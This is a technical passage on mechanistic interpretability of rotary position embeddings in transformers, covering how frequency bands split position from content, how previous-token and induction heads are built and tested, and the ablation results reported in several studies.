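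Frequency scaling affects heads that attend to the previous token. If a pair's contribution peaks at offset 1, dividing its frequency by 4 moves the peak to offset 4. Wang and colleagues warn that uniform scaling shifts these heads' attention further back. YaRN avoids much of this problem by leaving the high-frequency pairs unchanged.

Wu and colleagues also tested Llama-2-7B on long sequences of arithmetic problems, where longer texts contain more problems but each problem stays the same length. Interpolation let the model answer some problems beyond its training length of 4,096 tokens, but it lowered accuracy throughout the text. At about 16,000 tokens, the perplexity on the answers was about 16, worse than the 10 from guessing uniformly among the ten digits.

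For natural language, curves of how much information tokens share at different distances had similar shapes whether the same text was divided into coarser or finer tokens. This suggests that language looks roughly alike at different scales, which would help explain why interpolation works better on ordinary text than on arithmetic.

### Heads that can use only chosen frequencies

Urrutia and colleagues trained one-layer models with a single head and a single rotary pair, whose frequency they set. They designed one task that depends only on position and another that depends only on content.

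- In the index task, the model receives a list of symbols followed by a number and must return the symbol at that position.
- In the retrieval task, the model receives a list of symbols with attached numbers, followed by one of the symbols, and must return the number attached to it.

Accuracy was poor on the index task at low frequencies and on the retrieval task at high ones, which broadly supports the division between position and content. But Urrutia and colleagues show that their solution to the index task becomes ambiguous if the pair makes more than one full turn over the list. The best pair for finding a position in a list of 1,000 symbols would therefore be quite slow, with a wavelength of at least 1,000 tokens. This is consistent with Wu and colleagues' claim that the useful frequency depends on the distance the task covers.

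With an unsuitable frequency, accuracy also depended on where the answer was in the list. When the pair was too slow for the index task, accuracy followed a U-shaped curve, lowest in the middle. When the pair was too fast for the retrieval task, the curve was inverted, highest in the middle.

The U arises because a requested position in the middle shares attention with close neighbors on both sides, while one at either end has neighbors on only one side. In the trained index model, the keys all point in nearly the same direction before rotation, and the query's angle encodes the requested position. The score at a position k steps from the requested one is then A cos(θk). With 11 positions, θ = 0.1 and A = 100, a requested position in the middle gets 40% of the attention, and one at either end gets 57%.

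The upside-down curve for retrieval may arise because a single pair has the same phase for every match. If that phase makes matches strongest at middle distances, they weaken toward both ends of the list.

A third task combined position and content. The model was given a symbol that had appeared more than once and had to return the number attached to its last occurrence. A head with a single pair couldn't solve this, but a head with one unrotated pair and one rotating pair could, as long as the rotating pair didn't rotate too fast. In the solution Urrutia and colleagues construct, the unrotated pair finds the matching symbols and the rotating pair selects the latest. This shows that pairs can divide the work this way in small models, but not that they do so in larger ones.

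### Letting training choose the frequencies

Training the frequencies can reveal which ones help reduce a model's loss. Karypis and colleagues did this with LeRoPE, which starts from the usual frequencies and learns one scaling factor for each pair of dimensions, shared by all heads and layers. They trained models with 52 million to 2.5 billion parameters on web text, mostly in sequences of 2,048 tokens.

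Training left the fast pairs close to their usual frequencies but pushed the slowest pairs' frequencies close to zero, so those pairs hardly rotated. In models trained on longer sequences, more of the slow pairs kept their usual frequencies. Training thus moved toward something like p-RoPE without anyone choosing p, which supports Barbero and colleagues' view of the slowest pairs.

But one fairly slow pair became strongly positional. In the 2.5-billion-parameter model, it had a wavelength of 4,170 tokens, and its average contribution depended almost entirely on distance. Removing it raised the loss by 0.762, while removing any other pair raised it by at most 0.069. These results are hard to reconcile with a simple rule that slow pairs carry content.

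Karypis and colleagues report this pair for six models trained on web text. In those models, the pair's frequency multiplied by the training length was between 2.71 and 3.09. Wu and colleagues' formula predicts π, or 3.14, if the span of dependencies equals the training length. Karypis and colleagues didn't design their experiment to test that formula, so the agreement may be partly a coincidence. In models trained on Python code, the product was about 2.5 for a training length of 2,048 tokens and 3.1 for 8,192.

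The positional pair also explains why these models' predictions quickly get worse beyond the training length. Its contribution is negative or near zero throughout that length but becomes positive beyond it. Interpolating only this pair prevented most of the decline.

Standard rotary models trained in the same way spread their positional contributions over several pairs, each with a much smaller effect, instead of developing a single dominant pair. The result therefore shows what training produces when it can change the frequencies, and an analyst shouldn't expect to find the same pair in an ordinary model.

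Learned frequencies also improved the models slightly. An ordinary rotary model needed 3.4% more computation to match the largest LeRoPE model. Taking the frequencies from one LeRoPE run and keeping them fixed in another recovered 64% of the gain, so part of the benefit came from learning the frequencies together with the other weights.

AdaRoPE, by Wang and colleagues, learns separate frequencies for each head or group of heads, along with a factor that sharpens or flattens the head's attention. Deeper layers tended to learn lower frequencies. In a 430-million-parameter model, making all heads share one set of frequencies raised the loss from 2.663 to 2.685. But Karypis and colleagues found no benefit from separate frequencies for each head. The two studies don't settle whether heads need their own frequencies, because they used different data and very different amounts of training, and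 AdaRoPE also learned the sharpness of attention.

Wang and colleagues also extended a small model to longer texts and then reset the learned frequencies of one head at a time. Resetting most heads barely changed the loss. A few had a much larger effect, and the largest came from the head that was best at retrieving a planted piece of information. An effect of frequency in a whole model may therefore come mainly from a few heads.

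### Large, constant values in slow pairs

In many models, a few slow pairs have very large query and key values whose directions hardly change from token to token. Jonasson calls some of these pairs rotary offset features. In such a pair, the average query and key contribute more at offset 0 than at any other distance within the context.

This definition limits which pairs can qualify. The contribution is A cos(θd + φ), and it must fall at first, so the phase φ has to be between 0 and π. It returns to its starting value when θd reaches 2π − 2φ. If L is the context length, staying below the starting value until then requires

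φ < π − θL/2

Since φ is positive, θL must also be less than 2π, so the pair can't complete a full turn within the context. In Phi-1, pair 10 turns slightly more than once over the 2,048-token context and pair 11 turns less than once. The largest norms increase sharply between these two pairs, as the limit predicts.

Jonasson also calculated what one Phi-1 head's average scores would be without its largest slow pair, number 12. Over the first 50 tokens, removing the pair raised all the scores by nearly the same amount, which doesn't change the attention weights. At longer distances, the other pairs' contributions sometimes peaked again, and without pair 12 the head would have attended to some distant tokens. Pair 12 therefore helps suppress attention to distant tokens, and it also helps create the attention sinks described earlier.

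Gemma 7B's apostrophe head may have a similar feature. Barbero and colleagues say its pair 118 carries content because it distinguishes the start token from ordinary tokens. Their average vectors for ordinary tokens give a phase of about 127 degrees. The pair turns about 94 degrees over 8,000 tokens, which makes Jonasson's limit 133 degrees. The phase is below that limit, so the pair meets the definition.

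The effect on distant tokens could be large. For ordinary tokens, the pair's contribution falls from −85.5 at offset 0 to −141 at about 4,500 tokens. Dividing by 16 gives a difference of 3.5, which reduces a distant token's attention weight by a factor of about 32 relative to a nearby one. This calculation assumes that the average vectors stay the same in long texts, which Barbero and colleagues didn't test. If the vectors do stay the same, the pair carries both content and position.

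According to Wu and colleagues, Jin and colleagues (2025) also found that unusually large query and key values occur in particular dimensions, are closely tied to rotation, and are important for understanding information in the context. This suggests they matter for content, but a large value could also contribute to an attention sink or suppress distant tokens, as in Phi-1.

### Where the accounts agree and conflict

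All of these studies are consistent with fast pairs being best at separating neighboring tokens. They also largely agree that the slowest pairs, which turn only slightly within the training length, don't need to rotate. Karypis and colleagues cite work by Oka and colleagues (2026), who stopped rotating the lowest-frequency pairs in trained models and found little loss in performance.

The conflict is over pairs that make between about a quarter turn and one full turn within the training length. Barbero and colleagues treat these pairs mainly as channels for content and see their rotation as a disadvantage. Wu and colleagues see the gradual rotation as useful because it encodes long distances. The dominant pair in LeRoPE and pair 12 in Phi-1 support Wu and colleagues' view. However, both descriptions can be true of the same pair, because a pair that helps match content at short distances can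 also encode position over long ones.

For this reason, a pair's number or frequency alone is a poor indicator of its role. The frequency multiplied by the longest distance of interest is a better one.

### Testing one band in one head

To find out what a band of frequencies does in a particular head, start with the queries and keys before rotation. Because the rotation is known, an analyst can calculate the contribution of every key vector x at every offset d, including offsets where x didn't occur in the text:

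c(x, d) = aₓ cos(θd) + bₓ sin(θd)

Here aₓ and bₓ are the coefficients defined earlier, for one fixed query. The variation in c then divides into three parts.

- The position part is the variance across offsets after averaging over keys.
- The content part is the variance across keys after averaging over offsets.
- The mixed part is the rest, where the effect of a key's content depends on its distance.

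For example, suppose a pair contributes 8 cos(θd) for a key that matches the query and nothing for a key that doesn't. If the pair turns from 0 to 0.1 radians between two offsets, the matching key's contributions are 8 and 7.96, and almost all of the variance is content. If the pair makes half a turn instead, they are 8 and −8. Each key's average over the two offsets is then zero, so the content part disappears, and the variance is half position and half mixed. The same pair can therefore look like a content channel in a short text and a positional one in a long text.

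This calculation describes what the band contributes but doesn't show whether the head depends on it. Two changes to the head's scores can test that separately.

1. To remove distance information, rotate the band by the same angle at every offset. Use the angle for a typical distance in the task, because the angle for offset 0 could also weaken a match that the head has learned to make at that distance.
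2. To remove content, replace the band's part of each key with the average over ordinary tokens, and then rotate it as usual. Leave the attention sinks unchanged at first and test them separately.

| Effect of a constant angle | Effect of average keys | Likely role of the band |
|---|---|---|
| Small | Large | Content, at the distances tested |
| Large | Small | Position |
| Large | Large | Both, or content matching that depends on distance |
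| Small | Small | Little influence, or other pairs compensate |

The analyst should change only this head's scores, not the stored keys, which other heads may share, then recompute the attention weights and check whether the model's predictions change too. Changing other bands with similar energy provides a comparison, since any large disturbance can affect a head.

The test should cover several text lengths. For pair 118 in Gemma 7B's apostrophe head, holding the angle constant should change little in a text of 100 tokens. In a text of 5,000 tokens, it should noticeably increase attention to distant ordinary tokens relative to nearby ones, if the average vectors stay the same.

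## Explaining a previous-token head in a rotary model

A previous-token head is a good test case for these methods because its behavior is easy to state and Barbero and colleagues show how to build one from rotations. They prove that, for any fixed text length, the attention weight on the previous token can be made arbitrarily close to 1.

### Building the head

The head needs three steps.

1. Give every token the same key v, whatever the token is.
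2. Give every token the same query, which is v turned back by one token's rotation. In a pair with frequency θ, this is R(−θ)v.
3. Rotate as usual. The key at position n becomes R(nθ)v, and the query at position m becomes R(mθ)R(−θ)v = R((m − 1)θ)v.

After rotation, the query at m is identical to the key at m − 1. The phase of each pair is −θᵣ, and the score is

score(d) = Σᵣ Aᵣ cos(θᵣ(d − 1))

This is the earlier formula for a score that peaks at a chosen offset, with the offset set to 1. The published proof rotates the keys forward one step instead of rotating the queries back, which gives the same scores.

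For example, the four fastest pairs of a 128-dimensional head with a base of 10,000 have frequencies of 1, 0.866, 0.750 and 0.649. With every amplitude set to 1, the scores before scaling are as follows.

| Offset | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest pair alone | 0.54 | 1.00 | 0.54 | −0.42 | −0.99 | −0.65 | 0.28 | 0.96 |
| All four pairs | 2.72 | 4.00 | 2.72 | −0.24 | −2.84 | −3.45 | −1.90 | 0.49 |

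The fastest pair alone barely distinguishes offset 7 from offset 1. The other three pairs are at different angles by offset 7, so the total there is only 0.49.

Four pairs are still too few for a longer text, because their total rises again to 3.21 at offset 51, which is higher than at offset 2. Adding the next four pairs raises the score at offset 1 to 8 but leaves the score at offset 51 at 3.15. Slower pairs help rule out distant repeats like this one but do little to separate the previous token from its neighbors. With all 64 pairs at amplitude 1, the previous token's score is 1.91 higher than its neighbors' scores, and the four fastest pairs account for 1.28 of that.

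### How large the amplitudes must be

A peak in the scores doesn't guarantee a sharp peak in the attention weights. With eight keys and amplitudes of 1, dividing by √128 shrinks the four-pair lead of 1.28 to 0.11. The previous token then gets 17% of the attention, only slightly more than the 12.5% it would get if attention were split evenly.

Raising all four amplitudes to about 25 brings the weight to 90%, and raising them to about 47 brings it to 99%. Each amplitude is the product of a query length and a key length, so if the two are equal, both must be about 5 in each pair for 90% and about 7 for 99%. Trained models easily reach these lengths. Barbero and colleagues found lengths of up to about 10 in a last-layer head of Gemma 7B that attends almost entirely to the current token.

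They also published scores for Gemma 7B's first-layer previous-token head on seven tokens of an example text. After scaling, the previous token scored between 13.7 and 35.3 and the current token between −1.5 and 5.2. The smallest gap for any query was 10.6, which gives the previous token about 40,000 times the weight of the current one. The gap is this large even though the head's scores are well below their upper bound, as described earlier. A real head therefore doesn't need to match the ideal phases closely, as long as its queries and keys have large enough norms.

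### Why the head needs a position signal

Attention with no positional encoding can't form this pattern on its own. Barbero and colleagues prove it with a three-token text: a start token, a word and the same word again. In the first layer, the two copies of the word have identical residual streams and therefore identical keys. The query at the third position must give both copies the same score, so neither can get more than half of the attention. A previous-token head would have to give nearly all of it to the first copy.

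A rotary head handles this text correctly because rotation makes the two keys different even though the words match. GPT-2's L2H2, by contrast, tends to fail at repeated words.

The proof covers only a single head in isolation. In a deeper layer, earlier heads may have used the causal mask to make the two copies differ. Barbero and colleagues cite a proof by Kazemnejad and colleagues that a transformer can in principle recover positions from the mask in this way. A previous-token head can therefore still form in an unrotated layer after the first.

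### Fixed-offset heads in three trained models

Cheng and colleagues looked for heads of this kind in Gemma-7B, Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. For an offset Δ, they score a head by the average weight that tokens give to the token Δ places back:

fixed-offset score = average over texts and positions m of weight(m, m − Δ)

They computed it on 500 texts of 6,000 tokens each from LongBench v2, a set of long-document tasks, and counted a head if it scored at least 0.1. A head that spread its attention evenly over texts of this length would score about 0.001, so the threshold is far above chance. However, a head can pass it while sending 90% of its attention elsewhere.

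At offset 1, they list 39 of Gemma's 448 heads, 50 of Llama's 1,024 and 86 of Qwen's 784. Few of these attend only to the previous token. Gemma's strongest, L0H7, scores 0.904, but the next scores 0.364. L0H7 is probably the first-layer head whose scores appear above, which Barbero and colleagues call head 8 because they count from one.

Cheng and colleagues tested whether the pattern depends on meaning by repeating the measurement on texts of tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary. Most heads kept at least half of their score, and many attended to their preferred offset more strongly than before, probably because random text contains fewer related tokens to draw attention away. The table shows six of the heads they list at offset 1. The last three columns give results on ordinary text from the test described earlier, which left six fast, medium or slow pairs unrotated.

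| Head | Ordinary text | Random tokens | Fast unrotated | Medium unrotated | Slow unrotated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma L0H7 | 0.904 | 0.999 | 0.043 | 0.902 | 0.902 |
| Gemma L19H13 | 0.364 | 0.741 | 0.282 | 0.282 | 0.282 |
| Llama L0H2 | 0.560 | 0.656 | 0.114 | 0.530 | 0.557 |
| Llama L14H26 | 0.516 | 0.701 | 0.077 | 0.509 | 0.515 |
| Qwen L0H6 | 0.655 | 0.572 | 0.120 | 0.558 | 0.647 |
| Qwen L21H15 | 0.699 | 0.840 | 0.114 | 0.653 | 0.693 |

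Five of the six heads lose most of their attention to the previous token when the fast pairs stop rotating, and lose little when the other pairs stop, which fits the construction. The score of Gemma's L19H13 falls by the same amount in all three tests. This suggests that something other than the choice of frequencies lowered it, perhaps a difference in how the experiment recomputed the attention. Recomputing the scores with every pair rotating normally would test this, since the original value should return.

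Cheng and colleagues' random-token test supports the claim that these heads work without meaningful text, but not their broader conclusion that the pattern is intrinsic to the architecture. The heads still depend on trained weights, which give the queries and keys the necessary directions.

### Are the queries and keys really constant?

The construction requires all tokens to share one query vector and one key vector. Cheng and colleagues tested this by computing, separately for a head's queries and keys, the largest share of the vectors' total squared length that lies along any single direction. A share of 1 means that all the vectors lie along one line, so the matrix of these vectors has rank one.

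In Gemma's L0H7, the share is 0.89 for queries and 0.94 for keys, but only 0.34 for the residual stream that the head reads from. The average share across each model's fixed-offset heads is above 0.9 for queries, keys or both. It isn't always high for both. In Qwen's L21H15, the share is 0.96 for queries but 0.71 for keys, which leaves room for the key's content to affect the score.

A high share is also weaker evidence than it looks, because pairs with long vectors dominate it, just as they dominate energy. If a slow pair has the key (10, 0) for every token and a fast pair has keys of length 2 that point in random directions, the share is still about 96%. Since the fast pairs produce the previous-token pattern, an analyst should check each strong pair separately.

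Cheng and colleagues also asked how a head gets nearly constant vectors from such varied tokens. The query and key matrices aren't close to rank one themselves. In the first layer, where the input is just the token embeddings, the explanation differs between models.

- In Gemma and Llama, the embeddings lie roughly on a cone, meaning that they all make a similar angle with some axis. The head's matrices amplify a direction along which every token has nearly the same component. In the listed first-layer heads, this component varies by 4 to 8% of its average in Gemma and by 8 to 34% in Llama. Along a random direction, the variation is around ten times the average.
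- In Qwen, large biases swamp the part that depends on the token. In L0H6, the key bias has a length of 467, while the part computed from the token averages 7. The query bias is 13.5, against an average of 6.4.

Heads in deeper layers read from a residual stream that earlier layers have changed, so these measurements don't explain how those heads keep their queries and keys nearly constant.

### Weak peaks at offsets above 500

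Cheng and colleagues also searched for heads that attend to a fixed offset between 500 and 5,000. They lowered the threshold to 0.001, five times the weight each token would get if attention were split evenly over 5,000 tokens. They found such heads in Llama and Qwen but none in Gemma. One of the strongest, Qwen's L6H2, gives an average weight of 0.0075 to the token 2,294 places back. On random tokens, the average rises to 0.023.

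The peak at offset 2,294 could be a distant repeat of the previous-token peak, like the one at offset 51 in the four-pair example. This is a simpler explanation than the head having learned to look back 2,294 tokens. If we give Qwen's seven fastest pairs equal amplitudes and the phases of the ideal previous-token head, their total is 7.00 at offset 1, 5.71 at offset 2 and 6.48 at offset 2,294, where all seven pairs happen to be close to a whole number of turns.

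Two other results fit this explanation. Cheng and colleagues list the same offset for heads in layers 1, 6 and 24, and several of those heads, including L6H2, are also on their list of previous-token heads. Leaving medium pairs unrotated in L6H2 nearly doubled the weight at offset 2,294, from 0.0074 to 0.0138. Medium pairs can distinguish offset 1 from offset 2,294, so stopping their rotation should strengthen the repeat. These results don't show that every long-range peak has the same origin, but it is worth checking whether a peak is a repeat before looking for a purpose.

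### A head that needs both a token and an offset

Gemma 7B's apostrophe head attends to an apostrophe if one comes directly before the query, and otherwise to the start token. Barbero and colleagues report attention scores of about 7 for such an apostrophe, about 2 for the start token and between 0 and −12 for other tokens. After the softmax, the gap of 5 gives the apostrophe about 150 times the start token's weight.

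The slow pair described earlier contributes about 1.6 of the start token's score of 2 and lowers the scores of ordinary tokens by about 5.3. If an apostrophe's key resembles an ordinary key in this pair, the other pairs must contribute about 12 to bring the apostrophe's score to 7. That contribution probably comes from the head's fast pairs.

A head could use these rotary pairs to detect an apostrophe if the length of a key in them depended on the token. Apostrophes would have long keys with the phase of a previous-token head, and other tokens would have short ones. The contribution A cos(θ(d − 1)) would then be large only when the key is an apostrophe one token back. This mechanism is plausible, but the published norms and scores don't establish it.

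An analyst could easily miss a head like this when averaging over many texts, because few tokens follow an apostrophe. On random tokens, its fixed-offset score would be close to zero. Averaging scores separately for each type of key at each offset makes the head visible. The analyst can then test it by replacing the apostrophe with another token or by inserting a token between the apostrophe and the query. If the head needs both the apostrophe and its offset, attention should return to the start token after either edit.

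### Heads that read the offset from the current token

A head can also rotate its query back by i steps instead of one, where i depends on the current token. In *Positional versus Symbolic Attention Heads*, Urrutia, Sanchez Macias and colleagues (2026) trained two small models to see when such heads appear. Each model has 12 rotary layers with one head per layer.

- In the number task, the last token is a number that says how many places to go back. In "a b c d 2 3 1", the final 1 leads to the 3 before it, and the 3 leads back to the answer, c.
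- In the letter task, the second letter of each pair names the first letter of an earlier pair. In "a4 b7 cb dc", the last pair leads to "cb", which leads to the answer, "b7".

The training examples had 17 tokens and needed up to four steps. In the most influential rotary pair of the number model's second layer, the keys all point in similar directions, while the direction of each query depends on the number it represents. This is close to the theoretical construction, in which keys equal v and queries equal R(−iθ)v. The number model's first four heads relied mainly on fast pairs, with average frequencies between 0.87 and 1 radian per token. The letter model's heads all had average frequencies below 0.09.

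If a head's attention offset depends on the number in the query token, a fixed-offset score would make the head look weak at every offset. Grouping the queries by token reveals a sharp peak for each number. Because the head's keys are nearly constant, an analyst who checked only the keys could mistake it for an ordinary fixed-offset head.

Urrutia and colleagues then lengthened the inputs by adding tokens before the original text, so the correct answer stayed the same distance away. The letter model remained above 90% accuracy on inputs of up to 850 tokens, while the number model hardly generalized to longer inputs.

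They explain the difference through the gap between the highest score and the second highest. For a head with one rotary pair and vectors of length 1, they prove that the gap in the number task is at most

2π²/n²

for an input of n tokens. As the text gets longer, some wrong offset must come closer to a whole number of turns from the right one. The limit is 0.068 at 17 tokens and 0.002 at 100. A head that matches letters can use a slow pair, or one that doesn't rotate, and keep a larger gap.

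The single-pair theory predicts which task is harder to extend, but it doesn't fully describe the trained models. With eight letters and a frequency of 0.0027, the value used to illustrate the letter task, the corresponding limit reaches zero at about 290 tokens. The letter model still worked at 850 tokens, so it can't have relied on that pair alone. Heads with several pairs can also use slower rotation to rule out distant repeats in the number task, although the number model apparently didn't learn to do this on texts longer than its training examples.

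Urrutia and colleagues also gave one-step versions of both tasks to three large models, with reasoning switched off. The table shows accuracy by list length.

| Model | Number task, 12 items | Number task, 100 items | Letter task, 12 items | Letter task, 100 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.98 | 0.08 | 0.96 | 0.85 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.55 | 0.07 | 0.87 | 0.66 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 0.40 | 0.06 | 0.92 | 0.86 |

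The results agree with the prediction, but they are weak evidence about rotary heads because nobody outside the companies can inspect these models' attention. The study also dropped models that scored below 85% on a short version of the letter task, which biases the comparison in that task's favor. And the models had to count space-separated items, which may not be single tokens.

### Confirming a previous-token head

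For a head whose scores the analyst has already rebuilt correctly, the following steps test the whole explanation.

1. Measure the average weight at offset 1 on long texts, leaving out attention sinks. Report the weights at offsets 0 and 2 and on the sinks as well, because a score of 0.3 could mean that the head usually attends to a sink.
2. Repeat the measurement on random tokens, and on text where the same word occurs twice in a row. A head that relies only on rotation should still prefer the previous copy to the current one.
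3. For each strong fast pair, check that the queries and keys, including biases, have nearly the same direction and length for every token.
4. Compute A cos(θd + φ) for each pair from the average query and key, and add up the results. The total should peak at offset 1 and roughly match the head's scores on text that didn't contribute to the averages.
5. Leave several fast pairs unrotated, then do the same with equally many medium and slow pairs. Only the fast pairs should matter much for separating the previous token from its neighbors.
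6. Rotate the head's queries as if each token stood one position earlier, and leave the keys alone. Attention should move from offset 1 to offset 2. Rotating the queries as if each token stood one position later should move it to the current token.

The sixth step is the most direct test because it changes only the rotation. If the pattern comes from matching content through slow pairs, a shift of one position should hardly affect it.

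Several other kinds of head can look like a previous-token head in the first step.

- **An attention sink in short texts.** The second token's predecessor is the start token. In a ten-token text, a head that always attends to the start token has a fixed-offset score of 1/9, or 0.11, at offset 1. This would pass the 0.1 threshold. Using long texts and leaving out the sink avoids this.
- **A preference for related words.** Neighboring tokens often belong to the same word or phrase, so a content head may attend to the previous token frequently. Cheng and colleagues found that a threshold of 0.001 would count almost every head at offsets below ten. Random tokens remove most of this effect.
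- **A general preference for nearby tokens.** Such a head may give the previous token 15% of its attention and the tokens on either side nearly as much. Comparing neighboring offsets exposes it.
- **An induction head in alternating text.** In "a b a b", the last token's earlier copy is two places back, and the token that followed that copy is the previous token. An induction head therefore attends to offset 1 here, but it will attend elsewhere if the repeated phrase is longer.

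## Explaining an induction head in a rotary model

Previous-token heads matter largely because other heads use their output. The best-known of these other heads is the induction head. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines it by two behaviors on a repeated sequence of random tokens.

- **Prefix matching.** The head attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token.
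- **Copying.** The head's output raises the logit of that token, which is the model's score for it as the next token.

Because the tokens are random, the model can't have memorized the continuation. But the definition only covers behavior, and at least two different algorithms produce that behavior.

### The circuit on a short text

Given a start token followed by "blue fox ran home blue", a model that continues the pattern should predict "fox". The usual circuit makes this prediction in three steps.

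1. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head copies each token's predecessor into that token's residual stream.
2. In a later layer, the induction head computes its query at the last "blue" from the token itself. It computes its keys from what the previous-token head wrote.
3. The query matches the key at "fox", whose stream records that "blue" came before. The head attends there and copies "fox" to the output.

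| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | start | blue | fox | ran | home | blue |
| Recorded predecessor | start | start | blue | fox | ran | home |
| Match with "blue" | no | no | yes | no | no | no |

Step 2 is K-composition. The circuit needs two layers because the embedding of "fox" contains no information about "blue".

Without the start token, the first "blue" could attend only to itself, so it would record "blue" as its own predecessor and create a false match. Wang and Sato (2025), in *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head*, derive the output of a small model with this circuit, and their formula includes a term for this case.

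To write the match as a formula, let O be the combined value and output matrix of the previous-token head, so that it adds O tₙ₋₁ to the stream at position n. In a model without rotation, the induction head's score then contains the term

tₘᵀ W O tₙ₋₁

This is large when the current token tₘ matches the key's predecessor tₙ₋₁, provided WO acts roughly like the identity matrix on token vectors. A rotary model replaces W with W(d), which changes with the offset d.

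The weights of trained models contain this connection. Hengyu Li measured how strongly each induction head's query-key matrix overlaps with what every earlier head writes. In GPT-2, L4H11 again ranked first, this time for three induction heads. In Pythia-410m, L5H2 ranked first for L8H6 (among 128 earlier heads), L10H9 (among 160) and L11H14 (among 176). This ranking ignores rotation, which is a reasonable approximation in Pythia because most coordinates don't rotate, but it could mislead in a fully rotated model.

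### Pointer arithmetic in GPT-2

Olsson and colleagues also report evidence of a second route in GPT-2, which they call pointer arithmetic. This route uses the position of the earlier "blue" instead of a record stored at "fox".

1. An earlier head at the last "blue" attends to the first "blue", at position 1, and copies its position vector p₁ into the stream of the last "blue".
2. The induction head turns p₁ into p₂ when it computes its query.
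3. This query matches the key at position 2, whose stream contains p₂, and the head attends to "fox".

The later head's query now depends on an earlier head's output, a dependence Olsson and colleagues call Q-composition. The helix makes the second step easier because nearly the same rotation and shift turn any position vector into the next one.

The route needs position vectors in the residual stream, which a rotary model does not supply. The first head must copy p₁ from the value at position 1, and the shifted vector must then match p₂ in the key at position 2.

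Rotation in the later head doesn't solve the problem. The head could attend to "fox" by rotating its query back three steps, but only if the residual stream at the last "blue" contained the information that "fox" was three tokens back, and rotation doesn't add that information to the stream. A rotary model could in principle learn to build a substitute from position information that reaches the stream through the causal mask.

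Training may produce K-composition even when both routes are possible. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) trained a two-layer model, with learned position vectors and one head per layer, to recall the label that had followed an item earlier in the text. The largest entries in the first layer's weights linked each position to the one before it. The second layer matched the current token with the token the first layer had copied. The model therefore used the position vectors only to find the previous token.

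In *Emergence of Episodic Memory in Transformers* (2025), versions of GPT-2 small trained with larger position vectors had higher average induction scores. This fits both routes, since K-composition in GPT-2 also needs position vectors to find the previous token.

We can tell the two routes apart by changing what the earlier heads wrote at one position at a time. K-composition relies on information stored at "fox", and pointer arithmetic on information stored at the last "blue". Yedidia's "pirate" experiment changed the output of a previous-token head and so supports K-composition in GPT-2, but doesn't rule out pointer arithmetic in other heads.

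### What rotation does to the match

In this circuit, the previous-token head uses rotation to find the token at offset 1. The induction head has to match tokens at any offset, because a repeat can occur anywhere, and rotation interferes with this matching.

The record of "blue" stored at "fox" isn't rotated, because rotary embeddings rotate only queries and keys. The interference occurs when the induction head rotates its query by the position of the last "blue" and its key by the position of "fox". If the query and key for matching tokens point the same way in a rotary pair before rotation, the share of the match that remains at offset d is cos(θd). The table gives this share at an offset of 1,000 tokens. The first five rows are for heads with 128 rotated coordinates.

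| Coordinates | Rotation at offset 1,000 | Share of the match that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Base 10,000, slowest pair | 6.6 degrees | 99.3% |
| Base 10,000, pair 48 | 57 degrees | 54% |
| Base 10,000, middle pair (32) | 573 degrees | −84% |
| Base 500,000, pair 48 | 3 degrees | 99.9% |
| Base 500,000, middle pair (32) | 81 degrees | 16% |
| Pythia-410m, slowest rotating pair | 18 degrees | 95% |
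| Pythia-410m, unrotated coordinates | 0 degrees | 100% |

The slowest pair at base 10,000 loses only about 0.7% of its match score. The middle pair has made more than one and a half turns, so it lowers the matching token's score. At an offset of about 1,257 tokens, it would complete its second turn and raise the score again. A head that needs to match at every distance therefore can't rely on the middle pair.

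Raising the base makes more pairs usable. With a base of 10,000, 10 of the 64 pairs keep at least 90% of the match at a distance of 1,000 tokens. With a base of 500,000, 26 do. Pythia-410m leaves 48 of each head's 64 coordinates unrotated, and an induction head can match with those. Its slowest rotating pair loses 5% of the match at 1,000 tokens, which makes it a worse choice than the slowest pair of a fully rotated head.

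A small loss of alignment can have a large effect after the softmax. Suppose a perfect match scores 10 and 999 other keys each score 0. The matching token then gets 95.7% of the attention. At an offset of 1,000, its share falls to 95.4% if the match depends entirely on the slowest pair at base 10,000. If the match depends on pair 48 instead, the score falls to 5.4 and the share to 18%.

The head can reduce the loss by learning a different phase. If pair 48 is best aligned at an offset of 500 instead of 0, it stays within half a radian of that alignment from offset 0 to 1,000, which preserves at least 88% of the match. An induction head can therefore have a slightly weaker match at short distances than at medium ones.

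Experiments on trained models support the idea that slow pairs matter for long-distance matching. In *The Rotary Position Embedding May Cause Dimension Inefficiency in Attention Heads*, Chiang and Yogatama (2025) studied retrieval heads, which copy needed information from far back in the text. Removing these heads' slow coordinates in Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and OLMo 2 greatly reduced accuracy on questions about long texts, while removing fast ones did not.

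*Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* adds controls to this experiment. The models had to find a random five-character passphrase hidden in text from books. Removing the slowest 32 of 128 coordinates from the retrieval heads reduced accuracy from 1.00 to 0.18, while removing 32 random coordinates left it at 0.98. Removing the slowest 32 from other heads in the same layers had no effect.

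A retrieval head need not be an induction head, because it can respond to a question without any repeated token. But the passphrase task overlaps with induction, because once the model has produced the first characters of the passphrase, the rest continues a sequence that appeared earlier. The experiment also removed the slow coordinates entirely, so it shows that the heads depend on those coordinates but doesn't show whether their slow rotation matters.

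*Full Attention Strikes Back* (2026) applies the same idea. It uses the slow pairs of retrieval heads to select the tokens worth attending to, which avoids computing the full score for every token.

### Removing the direction-sensitive part of one head

The induction head depends on the previous-token head, so disrupting rotation in the earlier head should impair induction. Hengyu Li tested this by removing the sine terms (the Sᵣ matrices in the earlier formula for W(d)) from one head's scores. Only these terms distinguish a token before the query from one after it. The removal leaves unrotated coordinates unchanged.

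In the ideal previous-token head with four fast pairs, the change lowers the score for the previous token from 4.00 to 1.88 and the score for the one before that from 2.72 to −0.06. The current token's score stays at 2.72, which is now the highest. At each position, the head would then mainly record the current token instead of the previous one. In the example text, the induction head would match the earlier "blue" and tend to predict "blue" again instead of "fox".

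Li applied the ablation to every head in three models, one head at a time, and measured the loss on an induction task. The table shows the head with the largest effect in each model. The last column converts the average loss into a typical probability for the correct token.

| Model | Head | Loss before | Loss after | Probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410m | L5H2 | 0.52 | 2.24 | 59% to 11% |
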